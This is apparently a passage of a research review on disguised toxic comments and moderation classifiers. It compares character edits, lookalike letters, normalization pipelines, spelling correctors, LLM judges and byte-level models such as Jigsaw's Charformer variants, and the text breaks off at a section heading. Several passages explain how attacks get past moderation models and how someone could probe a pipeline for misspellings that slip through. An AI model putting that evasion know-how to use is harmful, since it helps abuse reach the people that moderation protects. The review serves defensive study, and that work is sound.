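The paper also omits the thresholds and the versions of the two commercial services. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on training chatbots without making them toxic, gives more detail. It used a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective and OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag from a model called "text-moderation-latest". That name refers to whatever version was current at the time, so nobody could repeat the test exactly from the name alone. In that study, which did not disguise the text, the two services had average F1 scores of 70% and 74.5%.

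### Random edits and edits to chosen words

Other recent results look much better. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusaqer and Saquer (2026) altered 3,000 tweets at random and tested two models on them. One was a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, and the other was RoBERTa-OTA, their own version, which adds a small network that represents how categories of hate relate to one another.

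| Edit | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 5% of characters deleted, replaced or inserted | 92–93% | 94–95% |
| 15% of characters deleted, replaced or inserted | 77–81% | 79–85% |
| 30% of words deleted | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| 30% abbreviations | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 30% slang | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The losses are small at 5% but reach 13 to 21 points at 15%, so even random edits do serious damage when there are enough of them. The stability on slang may not show robustness, because the program probably found almost no words it could replace. RoBERTa-OTA's accuracy was identical at 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% slang, and RoBERTa's changed by the equivalent of one tweet in 3,000.

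The task was also different, because every tweet in the data is hateful and the models only had to decide whether it concerned age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. A tweet about religion usually contains several words that reveal its topic, so a model can still classify it correctly when one is lost. The models had no option to label a tweet harmless, so every error was a choice of the wrong category of hate.

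Random edits also tend to miss the words that make a comment toxic. Suppose a program alters four randomly chosen words in a 20-word comment. If the comment contains one insult, the insult stays intact 80% of the time. If it contains three, the chance of altering all three is 4/20 × 3/19 × 2/18, or 1 in 285. An attacker who knows which words are insults needs only three edits to alter them all.

Emmery, Kádár and colleagues compared random and chosen edits on the same classifier in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Ask.fm, MySpace, Twitter and YouTube. A separate classifier picked out the influential words in each bullying post, usually one to three, and language models proposed replacements. The program never checked whether a replacement fooled BERT, so the attack resembles one by a person who knows which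 words are likely to matter but can't see the detector's score.

| Edit | Bullying posts detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 0.61 |
| Random synonyms, insertions, swaps and deletions | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Replacement of chosen words, six methods | 36.2–44.4% | 0.44–0.52 |

Random edits lowered BERT's detection rate by about 4 points, while replacing chosen words lowered it by 9 to 18. An older linear classifier lost more, which suggests that BERT made some use of context. But part of BERT's advantage may exist because some of the replacement words came from the same pretrained model that was fine-tuned as the detector.

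These edits replace whole words, so some of the missed posts may no longer have been bullying. In one example, "stupid" became "silly", and in another, "like" became "hate". Emmery and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with automatic scores, which rated opposites about as highly as synonyms. They did not ask readers whether the altered posts were still abusive. Changes of meaning therefore probably explain part of the gap between random and chosen edits.

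### Large language models as judges

A site can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic. These models are trained on a lot of misspelled text, and *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that they tolerate severely broken tokens and heavy character noise on general tasks. However, a model may recognise "id10t" and still misjudge a toxic comment as a joke.

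Kang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024.

| Text | GPT-4o-mini | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| DynEscape comments before the edits | 85.8% | 87% (implied) |
| DynEscape comments after the edits | 69.5% | 64.7% |
| NoisyHate, human-written spellings | 80.1% | 67.2% |

Ye and colleagues tested Perspective and GPT-4o-mini on their own dataset. GPT-4o-mini was slightly less accurate than Perspective on ordinary comments, but about 5 points more accurate on DynEscape's edits and 13 points more accurate on spellings that people had used. It still misclassified 30.5% of the altered DynEscape comments, but it had misclassified 14.2% before the edits, so nearly half of its error rate on altered text isn't due to the spelling.

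On ordinary text, language models aren't clearly better than smaller classifiers trained for the task. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that fine-tuned models detected toxicity slightly better than language models, while Perspective did no better than chance on the paper's data. A site that switched from a fine-tuned classifier to a language model might therefore gain accuracy on disguised comments but lose a little accuracy on the rest.

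Newer models may be better at recognizing disguised words. In the 2026 Chinese test, altering characters barely raised the share of abuse that GPT-5.4 and three other models missed, although they already missed most of it when it was unaltered. But *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* reports detection rates below 1% for abuse disguised by its visual layout, across thirteen moderation systems including commercial services and filters built on language models.

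#### False alarms

An early comparison shows how a model can look better at detecting toxicity simply because it flags more text. For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 sentences, most of them subtle abuse in normal spelling, and chose many because Perspective scored them low. Perspective caught 5% of the toxic sentences, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, caught 52% after seeing a few examples.

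Of the sentences, 72.4% were toxic, and 73% of those that GPT-3 flagged were toxic. These figures imply that GPT-3 flagged about half of the harmless sentences too, so it hardly distinguished between the two. When it saw no examples, it flagged 19% of the toxic sentences and about 10% of the harmless ones. Both Perspective and GPT-3 also reacted to swearing in harmless sentences. Perspective flagged all 18 such sentences, and GPT-3 flagged 83%.

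False alarms matter more on a real site, where most comments are harmless, than in a balanced test. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of toxic comments and 80% of harmless ones, which would match GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy on NoisyHate. If 50 out of 1,000 comments are toxic, the model would flag 40 of them along with 190 harmless ones. Only about 17% of the flagged comments would be toxic, so the site would still need moderators to check them.

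#### Cost

Language models also require far more computing. Piedras and colleagues give GPT-3's size as 175 billion parameters, about 1,700 times the 102 million in Perspective's base model. A BERT-based detector that Kang and colleagues trained can check about 220 comments a second, so 27 copies could handle the 500 million requests a day that Perspective received in 2021. A model the size of GPT-3 would need many times as much hardware for the same traffic.

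A site could lower the cost by sending only comments with unusual spelling to the language model and the rest to a small classifier. The language model would then handle the altered words that small classifiers handle worst. But a comment with a friendly introduction before the abuse has normal spelling, so only the small classifier would check it.

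## Restoring the text before classifying it

Before scoring a comment, a site can run a program that turns "id.iot" back into "idiot". This step, called normalization, can help the site catch more disguised abuse without replacing its classifier. It works even with a commercial service whose model the site can't change, but it helps only if the program recovers the word the writer disguised.

### One sentence through a pipeline

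The invented insult below contains six disguises. Angle brackets mark the two that a reader can't see, a zero-width character (ZW) and a Cyrillic о.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| None | You are a lázy, stu⟨ZW⟩pid, siiiilly cl⟨о⟩wn, an i d i o t and a mroon |
| 1. Standard Unicode form, accents dropped | You are a lazy, stu⟨ZW⟩pid, siiiilly cl⟨о⟩wn, an i d i o t and a mroon |
| 2. Invisible characters removed | You are a lazy, stupid, siiiilly cl⟨о⟩wn, an i d i o t and a mroon |
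| 3. Lookalikes mapped to Latin letters | You are a lazy, stupid, siiiilly clown, an i d i o t and a mroon |
| 4. Repeated letters collapsed | You are a lazy, stupid, silly clown, an i d i o t and a mroon |
| 5. Split words rejoined | You are a lazy, stupid, silly clown, an idiot and a mroon |
| 6. Spelling corrected | You are a lazy, stupid, silly clown, an idiot and a moron |

The table of lookalikes in step 3 converts the Cyrillic о, which step 1 leaves unchanged. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of machine-written text, uses a table that covers Cyrillic, Greek and several decorative forms of Latin letters. Leetspeak is harder to map because the digit 1 can stand for i or l, and a program that converted every digit would turn "10 days" into "io days".

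Step 4 reduces any run of three or more identical letters to one. This keeps the double l in "silly", but it would turn "foooool" into "fol", which the spelling corrector would then have to fix. Kurita and colleagues used a narrower rule before classification, removing only characters that occurred more than three times in a row. It restored "stupiiiiddddd" but left "iidiot" unchanged.

Step 5 joins runs of single letters. It succeeds here because the word before the run is "an". If the sentence had contained "a m o r o n", the same rule would have produced "amoron".

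In step 6, a simple spelling corrector looks for known words within a fixed number of edits. For a written word *w*, it picks the candidate *c* with the highest value of

P(*c*) × P(*w* | *c*)

The first factor is how common the candidate is, and the second is how likely someone is to type *w* when they mean *c*. "Mroon" is one swap away from "moron" but also one missing letter away from "maroon". A corrector that chose "maroon" would remove the insult before the text reached the classifier.

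Step 2 has to come before step 4 because an invisible character between two repeated letters would break up the run that step 4 detects. Step 4 has to come before step 6 because a spelling like "siiiilly" has three extra letters, which may put "silly" outside the corrector's limit.

### The 2018 filter for Perspective

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a filter in front of Perspective. It searches each comment for a list of toxic terms, allowing for substituted symbols, inserted punctuation or spaces, and repeated letters. It then replaces any disguised term, such as "!d10ts", with the plain spelling.

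They took 24 comments from Perspective's demonstration page and generated 1,000 moderately disguised versions of each and 1,000 heavily disguised ones. They then averaged the scores for each comment.

| Result | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Comments averaging about 0.5 or less without the filter | 18 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Comments averaging within 0.03 of the original score with the filter | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
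| Largest remaining loss with the filter | 0.15 | 0.26 |

This test was unusually favourable to the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the filter's list of 23 terms by scoring the words in the same 24 comments, so the list already contained the words they disguised. They also generated the edits with the scheme from Rojas-Galeano's earlier paper on the filter. A real site would have to list insults in advance, and the filter would miss any new ones. The filter also could not undo swapped letters, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

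To avoid false alarms on negated insults, a second version of the filter deleted phrases such as "not idiots". This lowered the toxicity score of one sentence ending in "they are NOT idiots" from 0.86 to 0.25, but left the sentence cut off after "they are". Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano also tried replacing a negated insult with its opposite, such as "clever", which gave nearly the same score as deletion and kept the sentence grammatical.

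### Normalizers against four attacks

In 2022, Le and colleagues tested normalization against an attacker who could query the classifier with the normalizers in place. They started with a program that strips accents, then added a list of lookalike characters, and finally NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. The table shows attack success rates on toxic comments.

| Attack and classifier | No normalizer | Accents | Accents and lookalikes | All three |
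|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER on RoBERTa | 100% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| VIPER on BERT | 8% | – | 7% | 12% |
| DeepWordBug on RoBERTa | 52% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepWordBug on BERT | 56% | – | 4% | 2% |
| TextBugger on RoBERTa | 77% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| TextBugger on BERT | 76% | – | 78% | 73% |
| ANTHRO on RoBERTa | 84% | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| ANTHRO on BERT | 72% | – | 76% | 65% |

The lower-case version of BERT already strips accents, so VIPER hardly worked on it and the "accents" column has no figures for it. On RoBERTa, stripping accents stopped nearly all of VIPER's attacks. Mapping lookalike letters back to ordinary ones stopped nearly all of DeepWordBug's attacks, which used lookalikes in this test.

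TextBugger's success rate barely changed because the attack can choose from several kinds of edit. If the normalizer undoes a lookalike character, the toxicity score doesn't fall, so the search keeps a swapped or missing letter instead.

NeuSpell helped more on the other two datasets, which contain hate speech and cyberbullying. Across both classifiers and all three datasets, it lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 percentage points, to 66.3%, and ANTHRO's by 7.5 points, to 73.7%. Le and colleagues explain that NeuSpell learned from common misspellings and random letter changes, which are closer to TextBugger's edits than to the spellings people invent. An attacker who can try many spellings also needs only one that NeuSpell fails to correct. Someone who posts a comment without access to the classifier's score can't run this search, so normalization probably works better against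 ordinary users than it did in these tests.

### Four spelling correctors on human disguises

Ye and colleagues tested how often spelling correctors recover the original word from the human spellings in NoisyHate. They compared two commercial services with NeuSpell and pyspellchecker, a simple program that uses the formula from step 6. Google's result comes from its search engine's "Did you mean?" suggestions.

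| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Special characters | Mixed capitals | Capitals that add a meaning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 96% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 93% | 58% |

The high scores for mixed capitals overstate how well the correctors work. Ye and colleagues converted each corrector's output to lower case before comparing it with the original, so "sTuPId" would have counted as restored even if the corrector had done nothing. Google's corrector scored 93%, which suggests that it damaged about 7% of words that needed no correction.

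All four correctors also did poorly on at least one edit that a simple rule can handle. NeuSpell restored only 29% of words with repeated letters, and collapsing the repeats first would probably have fixed many of these words.

Pyspellchecker came a close second to Google, although it ignores the surrounding words. Ye and colleagues suggest that it benefited from always returning its best guess, while the other tools left a word unchanged when their confidence was low. Always guessing helps on NoisyHate because every sentence contains a disguised word. On ordinary comments, it would also change unfamiliar names and slang, and a dataset of only toxic comments can't measure that damage.

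### Correctors that use the rest of the sentence

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained an LSTM to read a whole sentence in both directions and predict the intended words, much as a reader uses context to choose between "moron" and "maroon". The input for each word is its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Stuipd" and "stupid" produce the same input, so swapping inner letters achieves nothing unless another word has the same letters, as "there" and "three" do.

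The corrector has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and labels everything else unknown. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling unknown words: leaving them as written, passing them to a second corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing them with a neutral word such as "a". They tested these methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using an attack that tries edits until the label flips. The last three columns show BERT's accuracy.

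| Defence | Words restored wrongly | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Unknown words left as written | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Unknown words sent to second corrector | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Unknown words replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

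The second corrector made the fewest mistakes, but replacing unknown words with "a" protected BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the share of an attacker's edits that still produce different inputs for the classifier after correction:

sensitivity = average of (number of different corrected inputs / number of edits tried)

For models like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the corrector left unknown words as written and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". An attacker who tries 100 misspellings of a word therefore gets about 30 different inputs with the first method and 11 with the second, so replacing unknown words leaves fewer chances to find an input that BERT gets wrong.

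This advantage may not carry over to toxicity. Replacing an unrecognised insult with "a" removes it from the text, which is what someone hiding an insult wants. Given "You are a complete mroon", the classifier would receive only "You are a complete a". The replacement also changes correctly spelled names. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences from 89% to 84%.

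Kurita and colleagues built a similar corrector for toxic comments. Their contextual denoising autoencoder builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes the vectors to a small transformer. In training, a program altered 70% of the words in web pages and online comments, and the model learned to predict the originals. The toxicity classifier then used the model's internal vectors, combined with ordinary word vectors, instead of a corrected sentence.

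The table shows the share of toxic comments that this classifier and BERT caught.

| Edit | Wikipedia: BERT | Wikipedia: autoencoder | Tweets: BERT | Tweets: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Altered letters | 0.608 | 0.642 | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Repeated neutral words | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| Both | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.342 | 0.388 |

The autoencoder caught only 3 or 4 more of every 100 comments with altered letters, although it was trained on edits that followed the same rules as the test edits. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to know these rules in advance, but point out that they don't need to know which words an attacker will alter. They also argue that only a limited range of edits leaves a word readable.

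Averaging the scores of BERT and the autoencoder raised recall on Wikipedia comments with both edits to 0.725, but F1 fell slightly, from BERT's 0.596 to 0.590. Precision must therefore have dropped from about 59% to 50%, so the higher recall came with more false alarms.

### Restoring text with language models

More recent systems use language models to decide whether a correction makes sense. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, apply this idea to Chinese homophones in three steps:

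1. A program searches the text for strings that sound like an entry in a list of toxic words, ignoring tones and allowing for regional accents.
2. For each match, a language model compares the probability of the sentence as written with its probability after the toxic word replaces the match.
3. The program makes the replacement that raises the probability most, then repeats the comparison until no replacement helps.

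The first step alone produces many false matches. For example, 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"). The second step should reject that match in a sentence about a clean room, because "the room is very troll" is improbable. Ma and colleagues report F1 scores up to 71% higher than those of the best competing method on two Chinese datasets.

Restoration may work less well on popular disguises. Ma and colleagues note that people online use 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") for 垃圾 ("rubbish") more often than the original word. A language model that has seen this usage may assign the disguise a higher probability than the original and leave it in place. The classifier would then have to recognize the disguise itself as an insult.

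*MultiLexNorm++* (2026), which covers Asian languages, found that language models did poorly at standardising whole sentences. It therefore uses a smaller model to pick out the words that need changing, then a dictionary, and only then a language model. This limits cost and unnecessary changes.

In *ReCAST*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how long restoration takes. They used models with nine billion parameters to classify 1,000 real Chinese text messages as fraud, gambling, pornography or harmless.

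| Method | Accuracy | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the message as written | 75.8% | 0.67 s |
| Same, with 20,000 more disguised training messages | 80.6% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the message, then classify it | 83.4% | 1.42 s |
| Learn restoration in training, then classify directly | 86.6% | 0.71 s |

Restoring each message before classifying it raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points but doubled the time. In the last method, the model first learned to mark the disguised parts of a message, name the type of disguise and write out the original, and then learned to give only the message's category without writing out the original. Huang and colleagues point out that a separate restoration step can pass its mistakes on to the classifier, which may be why the last method was also more accurate. The messages are spam and scams, which tend to reuse the same phrases, so the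 gains could be smaller for insults.

### False alarms and other damage to harmless text

Even a low rate of wrong corrections can cause many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments contain disguised abuse and that restoration lets the classifier catch 80 of them. If the corrector turns a harmless word into an insult in 1% of the other 9,900 comments, it also adds 99 false alarms.

Names are especially at risk of being miscorrected. The Hebrew name Idit is one letter away from both "edit" and "idiot". A corrector that prefers common words would probably change "Thank you, Idit" to "Thank you, edit", which is wrong but harmless. One that looks for hidden insults would change it to "Thank you, idiot", which is abusive.

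Rules designed for English can also damage text in other languages. Dropping all accents would erase the difference between the Vietnamese words *ma* ("ghost") and *má* ("mother"). In Devanagari, the same step can delete the mark that joins the two consonants in अच्छा ("good"). A lookalike table would turn the Russian word сор ("litter") into the Latin "cop". A program can avoid this mistake by mapping only words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes every invisible formatting character, including those that Persian spelling requires.

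*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) gives some evidence of how normalization affects ordinary writing. It ran OpenAI's moderation model from September 2024 on 18,373 informal sentences in English, Korean and Vietnamese, in both original and standard spelling. Standard spelling raised the flagged share from 7.02% to 7.63% and changed the result for 385 sentences, which implies that about 250 gained a flag and about 135 lost one. Nobody checked which results were right, so some of the new flags may be abuse that the original spelling hid, and some of the lost flags may be abuse that the model missed after the spelling changed.

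Normalization can hide an insult, for example by removing capitals. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that converting "democRATs" to "democrats" may reduce the word's toxicity. A site could score both the original and the restored text and act on the higher score. This would keep the capitals for a case-sensitive classifier and prevent a bad correction from hiding abuse that the classifier catches in the original. However, it would double the number of texts to score and keep the false alarms from both versions.

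Scoring both versions would not stop someone who learns the pipeline's rules. If the pipeline collapses only runs of three letters, they can double a letter instead. If it uses a public spelling corrector, they can privately test misspellings until they find one that the corrector turns into a harmless word. The classifier then has to recognise whatever the pipeline missed. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning text was an effective defence when the detector was in use, but that cleaning the training data as well removed the altered examples the detector needed to learn from. The final version of the detector therefore trains on the original text and cleans only the text it classifies.

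## Classifiers that read characters or bytes

A site doesn't have to correct "stupiid" if its classifier reads pieces shorter than a word and the misspelling leaves enough of them unchanged. The simplest such classifiers use character n-grams, like the two that withstood typos and leetspeak better than the word models in the 2018 tests. Newer ones are transformers that read single characters or bytes, including one that Jigsaw built for Perspective.

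### Counting the pieces that survive

A classifier that uses trigrams (n-grams of three characters) breaks "stupid" into stu, tup, upi and pid. It adds up the learned weights of all the trigrams it finds.

| Spelling | Trigrams of "stupid" that survive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| stupiid | stu, tup, upi | 3 of 4 |
| 5tupid | tup, upi, pid | 3 of 4 |
| st.upid | upi, pid | 2 of 4 |
| stuipd | stu | 1 of 4 |
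| s.t.u.p.i.d | none | 0 of 4 |

A word model with only the normal spelling in its vocabulary would treat all five of these as unknown.

Inserting one character into a word breaks at most two trigrams, because no more than two span any gap between letters. Replacing a letter breaks at most three. A long insult therefore keeps a larger share of its trigrams after one edit than a short insult does. Inserting a dot into every gap breaks all the trigrams in a word of any length.

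The character models of 2018 used n-grams of one to five characters, so they split "stupid" into 20 overlapping pieces. Misspelling it as "stupiid" preserves 17 of them. Writing it as "s.t.u.p.i.d" preserves only the six single letters, which are almost useless to the model because they appear in most English comments.

Short pieces also occur in harmless words. "Stupendous" contains stu and tup, so it shares two trigrams with "stupid", the same number as "st.upid" does. Five-letter pieces separate the two words better, since "stupendous" contains neither stupi nor tupid, but they break more easily. A dot in any of the three middle gaps of "stupid" breaks both pieces. Using pieces of several lengths reduces this problem but does not remove it.

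### From character networks to transformers

Neural networks can learn how pieces of text combine instead of only adding up a weight for each piece. According to *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021), early character-level networks processed text one character at a time and performed poorly, so most researchers switched to networks that build a vector for each word from its letters. The toxicity classifier that Eger and colleagues attacked with VIPER worked this way, as did Kurita and colleagues' autoencoder.

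Networks that build word vectors from characters can give "stupiid" a vector close to that of "stupid", but most need spaces to separate words, so they would treat "youareanidiot" as one long word and "i d i o t" as five short ones.

CANINE, which reads Unicode characters, and ByT5, which reads bytes, are pretrained transformers from 2021 that don't divide text into words. Neither needs an unknown token for a misspelled word, but the input becomes much longer. A transformer compares every unit of a text with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Tay and colleagues put the average subword token at about 4.1 bytes. A 200-byte comment would then be about 49 tokens and need about 2,400 comparisons in each layer, while the same comment read as bytes would need 40,000.

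CANINE shortens the sequence inside the model. Charformer, which Google Research and DeepMind developed, does this with a tokenizer that learns to group bytes.

### How the Charformer tokenizer works

The tokenizer considers several ways of grouping the bytes around each position and blends them. It works in six steps:

1. **Look up the bytes.** Each byte *i* gets a vector *x*(*i*) from a table with one row for each of the 256 possible byte values. A convolution, which mixes each vector with those of its neighbours, then lets the later steps distinguish "abc" from "bca".
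2. **Form candidate blocks.** For each block size *b* from 1 to 4, the tokenizer cuts the text into consecutive blocks of *b* bytes. It represents the block that contains byte *i* by an average:

   *B*(*b*, *i*) = average of the vectors *x* in that block

3. **Score each block.** A learned linear function turns the block's vector into one number:

   *p*(*b*, *i*) = *w* · *B*(*b*, *i*)

4. **Convert the scores to weights.** A softmax makes the four weights at each position positive and makes them add up to 1:

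   *P*(*b*, *i*) = e^(*p*(*b*, *i*)) / [e^(*p*(1, *i*)) + e^(*p*(2, *i*)) + e^(*p*(3, *i*)) + e^(*p*(4, *i*))]

5. **Blend the blocks.** The new vector for byte *i* is a weighted sum:

   *y*(*i*) = *P*(1, *i*)*B*(1, *i*) + *P*(2, *i*)*B*(2, *i*) + *P*(3, *i*)*B*(3, *i*) + *P*(4, *i*)*B*(4, *i*)

6. **Shorten the sequence.** The tokenizer averages neighbouring vectors, two at a time in Jigsaw's version, and passes the results to an ordinary transformer.

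#### One position with numbers

Suppose a text begins with "stupid" and each vector is a single number. After the convolution, the values for s, t, u and p are 2, 4, 0 and 3. Suppose also that *w* is 1, so a block's score equals its average. The table shows the four blocks that contain the letter u.

| Block | Average | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| up | (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
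| stu | (2 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| stup | (2 + 4 + 0 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.42 |

The new value for u is about 0.04 × 0 + 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.42 × 2.25, or 1.9, and depends mostly on the two longest blocks. In a trained model, the scores reflect which groupings helped predict the training text.

The last step averages the new values of s and t, of u and p, and of i and d, so the transformer receives three vectors instead of six. For the 200-byte comment, halving the number of vectors reduces the comparisons from 40,000 to 10,000.

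#### What a dot changes

In "st.upid", the letter u moves from third to fourth place, and its four blocks become "u", ".u", "upi" and "st.u". Only the first is unchanged. The later letters also move one place, which changes their blocks too, because the tokenizer cuts blocks at fixed intervals from the start of the text.

The same shift occurs whenever a word starts one byte later in a comment, so the training text contains common words in every alignment, which makes the problem less serious. Tay and colleagues also tried overlapping blocks, which would cover every possible grouping, but found that the convolution worked about as well and took less computing.

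"S.t.u.p.i.d" is harder, for much the same reason as with trigrams. No block of four bytes contains more than two of its letters. The transformer can still connect letters from different blocks, but it has to learn from training text that letters separated by dots can spell a word.

Training can adjust the scoring function along with the rest of the model, whereas a WordPiece vocabulary stays fixed. But on two multilingual tasks, Tay and colleagues got better results when they left the tokenizer unchanged during fine-tuning.

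### Charformer on ordinary comments

Byte-reading models did slightly better than a subword model on toxic comments that nobody had deliberately altered. The table compares versions of T5, a Google transformer, with Charformer. GLUE is a collection of standard English tasks.

| Model | Civil Comments, accuracy | Wikipedia comments, accuracy | GLUE, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with subwords | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.3 |
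| T5 with bytes | 82.8% | 93.2% | 81.5 |
| Charformer | 83.0% | 92.7% | 81.4 |
| Charformer, smaller but deeper | 83.0% | 93.5% | 83.6 |

Tay and colleagues attribute the byte models' advantage on comments to the comments' irregular spelling. This is plausible, because the same models fell behind on GLUE, where the English is more standard. But the subword figures for comments come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The plain byte version of T5 did nearly as well as Charformer, so Charformer's main benefit here was speed.

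Tay and colleagues report that Charformer trained 28% faster than the subword model mT5, the multilingual version of T5, but processed only about half as much text in each step. When they doubled the text per step to match mT5's, Charformer was about a third slower, completing 1.01 steps per second against mT5's 1.54.

### Jigsaw's two models

Lees and colleagues adapted Charformer for Perspective in two sizes. The smaller model has 102 million parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 268 million and 28 layers. They pretrained both with a decoder, then replaced it with a simple output layer that produces the toxicity score.

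Half of the pretraining text came from a web collection that covers more than 100 languages, and half came from about 4.6 billion messages and comments that Perspective had processed or that partners had shared. The models learned to fill in hidden stretches of text averaging 20 bytes. The comments must have contained many real misspellings and disguised words, so the models had probably trained on altered insults before anyone tested them.

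For fine-tuning, the team used 38 million labelled records based on comments sent to Perspective, most of them in English. They compared the fine-tuned model with the existing Perspective, mT5 and a multilingual BERT that they had pretrained on the same comments. This BERT had a custom vocabulary of 200,000 subwords, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors make up about 154 million of the model's 235 million parameters, whereas a model that reads bytes needs vectors for only a few hundred values.

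#### Twelve languages

The main test used 1.3 million comments in 12 languages. The table shows AUC for four of them and the average for all 12.

| Model | Parameters | English | Hindi in Latin letters | Japanese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Perspective | – | 0.974 | – | – | – | – |
| Custom BERT | 235 million | 0.982 | 0.832 | 0.649 | 0.925 | 0.840 |
| mT5-small | 148 million | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.881 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
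| mT5-base | 278 million | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.997 | 0.906 |
| Smaller byte model | 102 million | 0.977 | 0.954 | 0.867 | 0.975 | 0.910 |
| Larger byte model | 268 million | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.919 |

BERT did best in English. Its AUC of 0.982 means that it ranked a harmless comment above a toxic one in 1.8% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for each of the byte models. A site that handles only English would have had a reason to prefer BERT, at least for comments with ordinary spelling.

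BERT probably scored low in other languages because its pretraining data lacked the multilingual web text that the other models had. Its scores don't show that subwords are unsuitable for those languages, since mT5 also uses subwords and did far better. The larger byte model beat mT5-base, a model of similar size, by only 0.013 on average.

The larger byte model scored 0.937 on a public contest in six languages, and mT5-base scored 0.924. The organisers had provided only English training data. The winning entry scored 0.954, but it combined several models with an estimated total of more than five billion parameters, far too many for a service that has to answer quickly.

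#### Mixed languages

Lees and colleagues also tested the models on comments in which a program found at least two languages, each making up a quarter or more of the text. Of the 32,196 comments from Perspective's traffic, 97% contained English and 26% contained Hindi in Latin letters.

| Model | Contest comments | Perspective traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Perspective | 0.752 | 0.716 |
| Custom BERT | 0.924 | 0.811 |
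| mT5-base | 0.939 | 0.873 |
| Smaller byte model | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Larger byte model | 0.945 | 0.902 |

Most of the rise from 0.716 to 0.902 on Perspective's traffic came from using one model for all languages, since mT5-base reached 0.873 with subwords. The old service was at a disadvantage because it had a separate model for each language. The testers had to pick one language for each mixed comment, and they picked English when Perspective didn't support the main language. These scores measure how well the models handle both ordinary bilingual writing and disguised abuse.

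#### Emoji, tweets and names of groups

The byte models had a clearer advantage on hate expressed with emoji. After further training for the task, they were 90.0% and 90.8% accurate, while the two versions of mT5 reached 86.0% and 86.8%. Lees and colleagues suggest that the learned tokenizer adapted to emoji during this training. Most emoji take four bytes, the size of the tokenizer's largest block.

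On hateful tweets, which the models had not been trained to recognise, mT5-base had an F1 of 0.577 and the larger byte model 0.551. The byte models also raised some false alarms about identity terms. For Japanese and Korean words for "homosexual", their AUC was 0.5 or lower in a test that compared harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that didn't.

### A test with randomly altered letters

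To test obfuscation, Lees and colleagues wrote a dictionary of substitutes for every English letter. The letter a, for example, could become "4", "@" or "/\\", and any vowel could become an asterisk or disappear. A program then gave each letter in English comments from the Civil Comments dataset a fixed chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen substitute. The team repeated this for chances of 0% to 50%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

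At a rate of 10%, "stupid" has a 47% chance of at least one changed letter (1 − 0.9⁶). The chance rises to 88% at a rate of 30% and 98% at 50%, where three of the six letters change on average.

The smaller byte model had a higher AUC than mT5-small, BERT and the existing Perspective model at every rate above zero. All four had performed about equally well on the unaltered comments, which suggests that the byte model wasn't simply better at recognising toxicity. The AUC of all four models fell as the rate increased.

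BERT was pretrained on the same comments as the byte model, so familiarity with real misspellings can't by itself explain why the byte model did better. The two models differed in their other pretraining data, architecture and training length, so the result is evidence that reading bytes helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect.

#### Recovery after training on altered text

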